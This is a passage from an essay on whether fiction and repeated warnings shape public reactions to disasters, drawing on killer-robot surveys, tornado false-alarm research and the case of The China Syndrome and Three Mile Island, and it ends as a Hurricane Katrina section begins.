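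The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing priming in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarise in an article for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked which films and series people had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, to remind them of the films before they gave their opinions. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots" for the weapons.

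Neither the reminder nor the label made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey that Carpenter describes, support for a campaign to ban the weapons was likewise the same whether or not the campaign's name included the words "killer robots". People who had watched a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. Most people gave moral or tactical reasons when asked to explain their fears in their own words, and few mentioned science fiction.

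Young and Carpenter randomised the reminder and the label, but not who had watched the films. The stronger reaction among enthusiasts after a reminder is evidence that recalling a known story can affect some people's opinions. It does not show that years of science fiction made them oppose the weapons, since people who worry about machines may also enjoy films about them. Later surveys have linked science-fiction viewing to attitudes towards AI and gene editing, but have the same weakness.

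### A story followed by an event

Most of this research measures a story's effect when no similar real event has occurred. Viewers of *The Day After* gave their opinions without a nuclear explosion in the news, and viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* gave theirs without an abrupt change in the climate. Priming also depends on what happens when a real event later resembles the story. A film could shape the reaction to an accident after years of no visible effect on opinion, or frighten its audience and make no difference when the accident comes.

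A direct test would need four groups, in what researchers call a *two-by-two design*. They would assign each participant at random to a disaster film or an unrelated one, and then to a news report of a matching incident or an unrelated report. Everyone would answer the same questions at the end. The effect of interest is the *interaction*, which is how much more, or less, the incident report changes opinion among people who have seen the disaster film:

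interaction = (film and incident − film only) − (incident only − neither)

The table below gives invented results for a question about whether a technology is dangerous. The first row shows the two groups who watched the unrelated film. The other rows show three possible outcomes for those who watched the disaster film.

| | Say "dangerous", no incident report | Say "dangerous", incident report | Effect of report | Interaction |
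|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated film | 40% | 55% | +15 points | |
| Disaster film: amplification | 44% | 67% | +23 points | +8 points |
| Disaster film: no priming | 44% | 59% | +15 points | 0 |
| Disaster film: dismissal | 44% | 50% | +6 points | −9 points |

The disaster film alone raises concern by the same 4 points in all three outcomes, so researchers could not distinguish them without including an incident report in the study.

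A negative interaction could also mean that the film had already convinced people, so researchers would have to ask participants whether they believed the report. Asking about blame, and about whether someone had planned the incident, would test effects that a danger rating misses.

Such an experiment needs a large sample. Suppose the film's average effect is a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the rise in concern in Norwich. Researchers would need about 800 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need about 3,100 to detect an interaction of the same size, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and random error from all four groups adds to its uncertainty.

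Finding an unexposed group is harder. Researchers can keep a new film from half their participants, but they can't remove *The Terminator* from anyone's memory, and many people who have never seen it know its plot. They could invent a story about an unfamiliar hazard, which would allow a clean comparison, but the story would lack decades of cultural familiarity. They could instead use a famous story and randomly remind half the participants of it, as Young and Carpenter did, and then add an incident report. That would test the effect of recalling the story just before the news, and would probably understate the effect of having grown up with it.

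The delay between story and event also matters. A participant may read the incident report ten minutes after the film, but the public may have had years to forget the story or hear it retold. Researchers could measure how quickly any priming fades by bringing some participants back after a month to read the report.

Neither the cinema surveys nor the experiments on dystopian fiction and killer robots include these four groups. Sometimes a real event follows a story that resembles it, as Three Mile Island followed *The China Syndrome*, but nobody randomly assigned people to watch that film, and every American who heard about the accident was in a group with an incident.

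## Do repeated warnings make people stop believing them?

Before a predicted disaster happens, people may have heard the warning many times and seen nothing come of it. In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz examined the hypothesis that each false alarm makes the next warning less credible, until people no longer protect themselves. Weather warnings offer the best test of this *cry-wolf effect*, because forecasters issue thousands of them and record what followed.

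### What people do after a false alarm

The US National Weather Service counts false tornado alarms as a share of all its tornado warnings:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct warnings)

The false alarm ratio for tornado warnings in 2003 was 0.76, according to *False alarms and close calls*, so about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. Forecasters could lower the ratio by waiting until they were surer before issuing a warning, but they would then miss more tornadoes.

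False alarms seem to increase deaths. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They thought the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to warn of more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse, because the two effects were about equal.

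However, casualty figures don't show how people behaved. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people within a month of a real warning in their area. They estimated that a county false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 per cent, and the odds of sheltering by about 39 per cent.

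Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with odds about 8 per cent higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of warnings they believed were false.

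Leaving home for a hurricane is a much bigger burden than sheltering from a tornado, so false alarms might do more to weaken trust in hurricane warnings. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents of two coastal towns less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42 per cent left for Bertha and 60 per cent for Fran, while 76 per cent made the same choice both times. If these figures cover the same people, about 21 per cent stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only 3 per cent did the opposite.

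Those 3 per cent are the only people whose behaviour fits the cry-wolf effect. But Fran was the stronger storm, which could have hidden a modest effect, and the study covered only one false alarm, not a long series. Residents also had little trust in officials. Between 6 and 8 per cent named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for the Weather Channel. Dow concluded that false alarms had hardly changed what people did but had damaged officials' credibility. She had no survey from before Bertha, so it is hard to say how much of the distrust was new.

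### An experiment with salt

Field studies cannot control how many false alarms people experience, but a laboratory experiment can. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes one, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the details. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Students received computer-generated advice each night, and LeClerc varied how likely frost had to be before the advice was to salt. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

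| Chance of frost needed for advice to salt | Nights with that advice | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students who saw the advice made the same choices as students who didn't. Trust rose as false alarms fell, as Breznitz's hypothesis predicts. Compliance also rose, but fell sharply when the computer missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

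The effect was modest in the range that matters to a forecaster. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly change trust, compliance or decision quality among students who saw only the advice. Telling students the probability of frost worked better. At the 20 per cent threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991, compared with a best possible figure of $920.

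### Why the studies disagree

Unlike LeClerc's students, the public does not see the outcome of every warning. People in the surveys by Lim and colleagues guessed that 39 per cent of tornado warnings in their area were false, while the average for their counties was about 87 per cent. Their guesses had almost no correlation with the real ratios. Trainor and colleagues likewise found that 65 per cent of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10.

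So people can't be deliberately discounting warnings according to the true false-alarm rate. They may still become less responsive without keeping count, which would explain why the actual false-alarm ratio predicted behaviour in the 2015 study and the perceived ratio did not. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that makes people less inclined to shelter. The county ratio is also a crude measure of each resident's experience. In the 2019 surveys, it was based on an average of about 13 warnings over five years, and some residents would have been away or asleep for several of them.

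The perceived ratio has a different weakness, which is that sheltering may itself make people notice false alarms. Someone who has spent half an hour in a cupboard is more likely to remember that no tornado came than someone who ignored the siren. This could produce the odd result that people who perceived more false alarms acted more. Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found the opposite relationship in 2017.

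People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In a survey by Trainor and colleagues, over 80 per cent of respondents knew that the term meant a predicted event that did not happen, but most of these also said, unprompted, whether the warning had been justified. If a tornado touches down just outside the warned area, the official count treats the warning as a false alarm, but people living in that area may see a lucky escape. Lim and colleagues found that people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk* even links experience of false alarms to a heightened sense of danger.

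The burden of responding to a warning explains less of the cry-wolf effect than one might expect. In South Carolina, a traffic jam on the only road out of Hilton Head led some people to delay leaving, and a few residents said they would stay next time because they worried about getting home again. But hurricane evacuations, despite being so disruptive, produced little sign of a cry-wolf effect. The clearest field evidence for one comes from tornadoes, where the usual advice is to go to a safe part of the house.

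Whether people learn why a warning failed may be a better explanation. Residents could see on television that Bertha and Fran were real and had hit the next state. Trainor and colleagues point out that there is no official way to tell the public that a tornado warning was false, or why. LeClerc cites a study of warning systems for car drivers that linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise their cause. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving some residents the reason for a false tornado alarm and withholding it from others.

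### Failed, pending and tiresome warnings

A warning has *failed* if the event it predicted did not happen by the predicted time. A resident of Carnation, a town in Washington State, told Nautilus that she no longer trusted a siren there because it had given so many false alarms. She would still have felt a rush of panic when she heard it, but would have waited to find out whether the danger was real.

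A warning is *pending* if its date has not come, or if it describes a continuing risk and gives no date. The warning from Board of Trade officers who complained about lifeboats in 1886 was pending for 26 years, until the Titanic sank. Sir Alfred Chalmers treated that warning as though it had failed when he pointed to the good safety record of Atlantic travel.

People can also tire of a message, whether or not it is accurate. This is called *warning fatigue*, and the war in Ukraine provides unusually good evidence of it because the danger is real. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts. People sought shelter quickly, but their response weakened over time and was weakest after they had lived under a long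 state of emergency. The reliability of the alerts did not explain the decline. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, by the same researchers, estimates that a sustained response could have prevented another 8 to 15 per cent of the civilian casualties in later periods. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (June 2026) still described people ignoring the sirens out of fatigue, although Russia was attacking with hundreds of drones several times a month.

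Writers often confuse fatigue from too many warnings with distrust caused by false ones. Gizmodo's *Warning Fatigue Might Have Made Texas Floods Deadlier* moves straight from one to the other, and *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of research on hospital alarms, found that some definitions mention only the number of alarms while others include false ones. The two problems need different remedies. In *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others*, some Britons blamed the constant stream of COVID-19 announcements and found it "impossible to keep up with the rules". They needed fewer and simpler messages, and better forecasts would not have helped them.

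### Catastrophes with no track record

Most warnings about a rare or unprecedented catastrophe have not yet been proved right or wrong. They have failed only where they included a date that has passed, or a probability so high that the years without a disaster count heavily against them. Suppose a listener starts out thinking it equally likely that a warning is right and that there is no danger at all. If the stated risk is 1 per cent a year and the warning is correct, the chance of 20 quiet years is still 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. After those 20 years, the listener should still give the warning a 45 per cent chance of being right. If the stated risk is 20 per cent a year, the chance of 20 quiet years is only about 1 per cent, and the listener should almost entirely stop believing the warning.

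Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a warning of a rare one, but each year can feel like a false alarm. LeClerc cites research in which people who experienced a series of outcomes judged a rare event less likely than people who read a description of its probability did.

Even when a warning of this kind is perfectly judged, the catastrophe will usually not happen. In the salt experiment, acting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20 per cent, because the precaution cost a fifth of the possible loss. If a catastrophe would cost 100 times as much as preventing it, the precaution is worth taking at a probability of 1 per cent. About 99 out of 100 warnings issued at that probability would be followed by no catastrophe, although all of them would have been good advice.

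Warning fatigue can set in while a catastrophe is still pending, even if no prediction has failed. Listeners may also lump together everyone who warns of it, so if one expert names a year and is wrong, another who gave no date can lose credibility too. Someone who dismisses earlier AI warnings as hype might mean that a prediction failed, that nothing has happened yet, or only that they are tired of hearing about it.

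### Restoring credibility

The salt experiment is the best evidence that stating probabilities helps. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests this is because people stop complying most readily when they take alerts for yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. Authorities evacuated the area around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976, and later observers judged the decision justified even though the feared eruption never came.

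But stating a low probability can also discourage people from acting. In an earlier version of LeClerc's experiment, where salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 17 per cent, students who saw probabilities of about 17 to 23 per cent salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. This is a problem for anyone warning of a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance. Adding a comparison may help. For example, LeClerc quotes an estimate that a smoker's risk of lung cancer is about 1.25 per cent, which seems larger when compared with a non-smoker's 0.22 per cent. Such comparisons can make people too cautious, so warnings should also give the absolute figure.

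A probability for a one-off catastrophe is also hard to check. If a forecaster gives frost a 20 per cent chance on each of 100 nights, about 20 of them should freeze, but a single catastrophe provides no such record. Warners can instead predict smaller developments that their reasoning implies should come first, with a date for each. Listeners can then judge the reasoning before the catastrophe, though the warner risks being proved wrong.

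When a prediction with a date turns out to be wrong, the warner should say so and explain why. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* gives governments the same advice about false alarms, though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for using probabilities. The explanation should make clear whether only the date was wrong or the reasons for the warning were wrong too. An engineer who expected a dam to fail within five years may have misjudged how fast a crack would grow, in which case the dam still needs repair. If there was no crack, people are right to stop worrying about the dam and to be more sceptical of the engineer's next warning.

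## Did The China Syndrome make Three Mile Island matter more?

*The China Syndrome* is the best-known case of a film that came out just before a similar disaster, and writers on AI policy have looked to it for lessons. The film may have enlarged the reaction to Three Mile Island, which was Kasperson and colleagues' main example of social amplification. But other factors could also have enlarged it. Americans had been arguing about nuclear power for a decade, officials contradicted one another for days, and the accident dominated the news.

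### The film

Kimberly Wells (Jane Fonda), a television reporter who usually covers light stories, is visiting a Californian nuclear plant when an alarm sounds. Because a gauge needle is stuck, the operators believe the reactor holds too much water, when it holds dangerously little. They recover in time, and the plant's owner calls the event a routine malfunction. Jack Goodell (Jack Lemmon), the control room supervisor, discovers that the builders did shoddy work, but his employers won't listen. He takes over the control room with a guard's pistol, and armed police break in and kill him.

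Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, explains that nuclear experts coined the phrase "China syndrome" in the 1960s as a joke about molten fuel sinking through the floor of a plant and on towards China. (Walker was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, the federal agency that oversees reactors, though he says it put no restrictions on his book.) In the film, a physicist tells Wells that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable, a line that became famous after the accident. Scientists working for the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had already used the comparison in the mid-1960s in a study of the worst reactor accident they could imagine.

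Jane Fonda described The China Syndrome as an attack on greed, not on nuclear energy. James Bridges, the director, conceded that it was not impartial, and Mike Gray, who co-wrote the screenplay, wrote privately that the film explained the "fundamental horrors" of the technology. The writers seem to have drawn on the anti-nuclear movement. An engineer in the film is named Greg Minor, and a real Gregory Minor was one of three engineers who publicly resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in 1976.

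The nuclear industry dismissed the film before the accident. Supporters of nuclear power sent information packs to news organisations, and a utility executive said the film had "no scientific credibility". General Electric withdrew its sponsorship of a television special in which Barbara Walters interviewed Fonda. The industry had a point about the physics. Its supporters accepted that an overheated core could release a great deal of radiation but denied that it inevitably would, and when part of the core at Three Mile Island melted less than two weeks after the film opened, it stayed inside its steel vessel.

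### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. *'We Are All Harrisburg'* (Del Pero, 2015) describes what followed. The backup pumps delivered no water because a maintenance error had left two of their valves closed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then failed to shut, letting cooling water escape. The operators had no training for this combination of signals. Like the operators in the film, they thought the system was too full, and they turned off the emergency pumps refilling it. Part of the core melted, and some radioactive material reached the outside air through the ventilation system of another building.

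Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, downplayed the accident and gave inconsistent explanations. Over the following days, officials advised about 3,500 people to leave their homes. A hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel then raised fears of an explosion, and about 150,000 people left.

The accident killed nobody. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that an independent review found no convincing evidence that cancer increased in the area over the next six years. The newspaper added that residents probably ran a greater risk by driving away than by staying.

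People at the time of the Three Mile Island accident were also reacting to what might happen next, and for several days the engineers could not agree on how bad that might be. The small amount of physical harm that occurred is therefore a poor guide to how worried residents had reason to be, and it does not by itself make the accident a clear case of amplification.

### How journalists used the film

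Journalists noticed the resemblance at once. *Three Mile Island*, *Time*'s cover story on the accident, described the plant's reassuring statements as sounding "as if they were taken right out of the script", but also raised the possibility that the film caricatured the industry unfairly. *Newsweek* ran images from the film with its coverage. A blog post, *Wednesday, March 28*, repeats a story about an editor at a major newspaper who asked which of his reporters had seen *The China Syndrome* and sent the three who raised their hands to Harrisburg, the state capital near the plant. The story comes from a 1982 book by Gray and the journalist Ira Rosen, and Gray had an interest in showing that his film had mattered.

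People on both sides of the nuclear debate borrowed the film's title. *The Three-Mile Island Syndrome* (1979) was a public television programme about the fears behind a large march on Washington that May. EIR's *The Harrisburg Hoax*, a special report from the circle of the fringe politician Lyndon LaRouche, argued that saboteurs had caused the accident and included a chapter called "The Jane Fonda Syndrome". This comes close to suspicion of foreknowledge, though only on the fringe.

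Other commentators thought the accident would soon be forgotten. Del Pero quotes the *Washington Post* columnist Daniel Greenberg, who compared it to the sinking of the Titanic because that had done no lasting damage to transatlantic passenger traffic. The *Wall Street Journal* stressed that nobody was hurt.

Months after the accident, the NRC reportedly called the film's effect on public perceptions "immeasurable". Later writers know the remark through *Rotten to the Core* (Shaw, 2013), a study of the film's part in framing the accident. Without the surrounding passage, it is unclear whether the NRC meant that the effect was very large or that nobody could measure it.

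A writer in the film journal Jump Cut observed that after the accident, audiences could no longer watch the film without thinking of Three Mile Island. The writer also complained that the news media treated the timing as a curiosity and ignored the film's influence on attitudes. TCM's *The China Syndrome* points out that nobody knows how the film would have done without the accident, but it was already a success. Within two weeks of its release, Columbia Pictures reported that none of its films had earned more outside a holiday period, and most of those two weeks came before the accident.

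Even so, few Americans could have seen it by then. It opened in just over 600 cinemas. If each had sold 2,000 tickets a day, which is a generous guess, the total by 28 March would have been

600 × 2,000 × 12 = 14.4 million tickets

or enough for about 6 per cent of the population. Suppose the film made its viewers 11 percentage points more likely to oppose nuclear power, which is as large as the whole gap in concern between American viewers and non-viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*. National opinion would have moved by about 0.7 points. Any larger effect must have come through journalists, through people who knew of the film without having seen it, or through people who saw it after the accident.

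### What the polls recorded

The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap compiled three decades of polls for *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1994. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30 per cent opposed it. Immediately afterwards, each side had about 45 per cent. Support recovered for a few months, then declined again. Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, describes the public as ambivalent after Three Mile Island, and finds a large majority against new plants only after the much worse Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

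Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* covers the first nine months in more detail, using more than 40 polls. The polling company Harris repeatedly asked whether people favoured or opposed building more nuclear plants in the United States.

| Time of Harris poll | Supporters' lead over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
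| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

The question had to stay the same each time because small changes in wording had large effects. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance of safety the question offered.

Between the last poll before the accident and January 1980, support for nuclear power fell by about 7 points and opposition rose by 7, which cut supporters' lead by 14 points. The change was real but modest for such a famous accident. People's own accounts suggest a bigger effect. In a poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42 per cent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and as many said it had not affected their opinion. Many of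 those who said they were less inclined must have been opponents already, or supporters who became less enthusiastic without changing sides.

Beliefs about nuclear safety hardly changed after the accident. A week later, 30 per cent of respondents told the Harris poll that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October 1978. The share who called them "very safe" fell by 5 points, but the combined share for "very safe" and "somewhat safe" rose from 64 to 67 per cent. In the October poll, 56 per cent opposed having a plant in their community and 35 per cent did not. When CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the question shortly after the accident, the answers were almost the same.

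The film was also not the source of one common fear. In a 1975 Harris poll, 39 per cent of people said a failure at a nuclear plant could cause a "massive nuclear explosion", which is physically impossible. In a *New York Times* poll after the accident, 36 per cent expected a mushroom cloud. The polls asked different questions, so the 3-point difference means little, but the belief was clearly widespread four years before *The China Syndrome*, in which no reactor explodes like a bomb.

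These results show that much of Americans' fear of reactors was already present five months before either the film or the accident, which counts against the view that the two together taught them that fear. Resources suggests that this earlier shift may explain why the accident had a fairly mild effect on opinion. Another reason may be that both sides could cite the accident in support of their position. Supporters of nuclear power saw that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents believed that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

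### Accidents that no film preceded

Earlier American accidents offer a rough comparison. On 5 October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit, and some of the fuel melted. On 22 March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled emergency cooling systems on one reactor, but the operators kept the core covered with water. Neither accident caused nearly as much alarm as Three Mile Island did in 1979. Nor did the 1961 explosion that killed three men at an army test reactor in Idaho, so the number of deaths does not explain which accidents become famous.

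*Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) attributes the muted response to Fermi 1 to the lack of a suitable frame. In 1966 American journalists had essentially one way to present civilian nuclear power, which the paper calls the "progress package" and Del Pero describes as presenting the issue in terms of society's commitment to technology and economic growth. In that frame, some melted fuel is a technical setback on the way to cheap electricity. Journalists had no anti-nuclear frame that would have presented it as a sign of worse to come.

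By 1979 there were several narratives about nuclear power. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* identifies two that were already dominant when news of the Three Mile Island accident broke. One, public accountability, is about companies and officials who put their own interests before the public's safety. The other, runaway technology, is about people who have built something they can't control. *The China Syndrome* combines them in its story of a company that lies about a nuclear plant close to disaster.

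The later history of Fermi 1 supports this argument. In 1975 John Fuller published *We Almost Lost Detroit*, which retold the accident as a near-catastrophe. The accident was nine years old, but by then a movement was ready to use it. Western Europe offers similar evidence, since the strength of each country's reaction to Chernobyl had little to do with how much the radiation had affected it.

Browns Ferry is harder to explain this way. By March 1975, critics of nuclear power had been on national television and had held a conference in Washington for 750 people, so a journalist who wanted an anti-nuclear frame could easily have found one. Yet in August, five months after the fire, Harris found that 63 per cent of Americans favoured expanding nuclear power and 19 per cent opposed it, so having a frame available was evidently not enough to turn the public against nuclear power. Browns Ferry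 had no film like The China Syndrome, but it also differed from Three Mile Island in other ways.

| | Fermi 1 (1966) | Browns Ferry (1975) | Three Mile Island (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to fuel | Some melted | None | Part of the core melted |
| Mass departure of residents | No | No | About 150,000 people |
| National anti-nuclear movement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Famous film just beforehand | No | No | Yes |

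Three Mile Island would have been a bigger story than a cable fire in any year because it involved melted fuel and days of uncertainty over an evacuation. Researchers can't isolate the effect of *The China Syndrome* because there was no similar accident in the late 1970s without the film.

### Coverage and confusion

The sociologist Allan Mazur's simpler explanation is that opposition to a risky technology rises and falls with the amount of news coverage. The Los Angeles Times cites "considerable documentation" for this view. Three Mile Island took up about 40 per cent of the evening television news in its first week, partly because little else was happening. In a 1984 study of the reporting, summarised in Bowdoin College's *TMI in Media*, Mazur argued that the accident came at the right place and time for heavy coverage.

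The Harris polls fit his explanation well. Support recovered as the accident left the headlines, then fell in October when a presidential commission published its report, although no reactor had failed in the meantime. A film released in March cannot easily explain that drop. However, the report was highly critical, so people may have reacted to its content as well as to the renewed attention.

The amount of coverage also depended partly on the film. Reporters were already paying more attention to nuclear power in March 1979, partly because of *The China Syndrome* and partly because President Jimmy Carter was trying to pass his energy policies. Some of the effect that Mazur credits to coverage could therefore have begun with the film.

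Officials made the story worse by contradicting each other. Jack Herbein, a vice-president of Metropolitan Edison, first called the accident "a normal aberration", and a company spokesman said there was no risk of a meltdown. The NRC then announced that a meltdown was possible. Many people who left the area said they did so because of conflicting information. Carter complained to the NRC's chairman that Metropolitan Edison was trying to protect itself and not the public. In poll after poll, most people accused the company of concealing the danger, while one person in four thought the press had greatly exaggerated it.

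Statements like these would have damaged trust even without the film, but trust is where the film is most likely to have made a difference. A confused press officer and a lying one can issue the same false reassurance, and the public has to guess which it is hearing. Someone who had just watched a fictional utility hide a near-meltdown, or had read in Time that the real statements sounded like the script, had an extra reason to suspect a lie. According to Bowdoin College, Mazur traced most of the errors in the coverage to official sources, which were often confused themselves. A pollster could have looked for the film's influence by asking people whether they had seen it and whether they thought the company was hiding something, though people who already distrusted utilities may have been more likely to see it.

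### A decade of argument

Organised opposition to nuclear power was much older than the film. Walker traces public fear of radiation to the dispute over fallout from bomb tests in the late 1950s. Local groups then stopped several proposed plants in the 1960s, and scientists began to question whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had only a few hundred members, recruited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader because its warnings about meltdowns were getting too little coverage. Print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400 per cent between 1972 and 1976, according to one estimate Walker cites. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis that uses Gamson and Modigliani's method, identifies four successive sets of anti-nuclear arguments over 34 years, including "Pandora's Box" and "Devil's Bargain".

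The anti-nuclear movement had mixed success with voters. In 1976 Californians rejected restrictions on nuclear power by two to one, and voters in six other states rejected similar proposals. But in 1977 about 2,000 people demonstrated at the site of a planned plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested more than 1,400. Voters in Kern County, a very conservative part of California, turned down a nuclear project by 70 per cent. In 1978 Montana approved sharp restrictions with 63 per cent of the vote, although it had no nuclear plants. That year college students and members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon ranked 30 hazards by risk of death. Both groups put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and motor vehicles.

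The industry was also in financial trouble. American utilities ordered a record 44 reactors in 1973 but only 11 in the four years from 1975 to 1978. The 1973 oil crisis had driven up inflation and interest rates, which hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants because nuclear plants cost more to build. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. By the end of 1975, they had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled 9. Protesters added delays and legal costs, but much of the damage came from interest rates and weak demand. In March 1978, a year before the film, *Business Week* wrote that the industry might "collapse altogether" within ten years.

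Neither The China Syndrome nor news coverage of Three Mile Island could have caused the collapse in orders, which began four years earlier, although the coverage may have made a recovery less likely. This timing rules out a popular version of the story, in which frightening news coverage was largely to blame for the near-paralysis of American nuclear power after the accident. The Los Angeles Times gave that version and quoted the British journalist Henry Fairlie, who described Three Mile Island as a scare without a disaster.

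Over a longer period, opinion seems to have followed energy supplies more closely than films or accidents. *Nuclear Cognition*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that supports nuclear power, links long-term changes in attitudes to how scarce people think energy is, and the division of opinion to cues from political leaders. In Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026), 77 per cent of Americans favour nuclear energy and 23 per cent oppose it. That question is broader than the one Harris asked about building more plants, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the fears of 1979 clearly did not settle public opinion permanently.

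The film probably contributed most in the first week, when it gave reporters a quick explanation of a meltdown, pictures, a phrase for headlines and a plot in which the company was the villain. Most of those ideas came from the antinuclear movement, which had spent years persuading people not to trust utilities and regulators with reactors. The same reporters might otherwise have found a thriller about a corrupt power company far-fetched. If the film had never been made, they would still have had a damaged reactor, a company that kept changing its story and well-informed critics to call. The reaction might have been slower and less focused on a cover-up, but it would probably still have been very large.

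### The Kemeny Commission

Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. Its report, published at the end of October 1979, concluded that the radiation would cause either no cancers or too few to detect, and that the main health effect had been mental stress. The commissioners mostly blamed people and organisations. Operators had poor training and a confusing control room, and the NRC had become too confident that its rules made plants safe.

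The commission also described a much closer precedent than *The China Syndrome*. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the water level. The reactor was running at low power, so the mistake did no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, warned colleagues in a memo that the same event at full power might well have damaged the core. He wrote the memo more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, but the company did not send new instructions to the operators there.

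The reforms dealt with these failures and had little to do with the film's story of bad construction and murder. The NRC required better training, clearer control rooms and more detailed emergency plans, and stationed more inspectors at plants. The commission had wanted a single administrator to replace the agency's five commissioners, but Carter kept all five and gave the chairman more power. Internal NRC reports later found that inspections were still often missing or inadequate. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and make sure operators everywhere heard about incidents like the one at Davis-Besse. The institute may have done more for safety than the government's reforms, since its staff knew the plants better.

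## What did it change that Hurricane Katrina had been predicted?

The memo about Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, but officials in New Orleans had been warned. By the time Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005, they had been able to read about the flooding of their city in the local newspaper, rehearse it in an official exercise and hear forecasters warn of it for three days.

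### Three predictions

Most of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind earth levees and concrete floodwalls. *In Harm's Way* (McQuaid and Schleifstein, 2002) explained that the ground under the levees was sinking, and that floodwater would have no way out and could stay for months. The article opened "Washing Away", a five-part series that the city's main newspaper, The Times-Picayune (2002), ran from 23 to 27 June. The series predicted that 200,000 people would be unable to leave before a major hurricane. An admiring article in the Sun Journal (2005), a Maine newspaper, quoted the series' forecast that in the strongest kind of storm thousands would drown and survivors would wait on roofs with little food.

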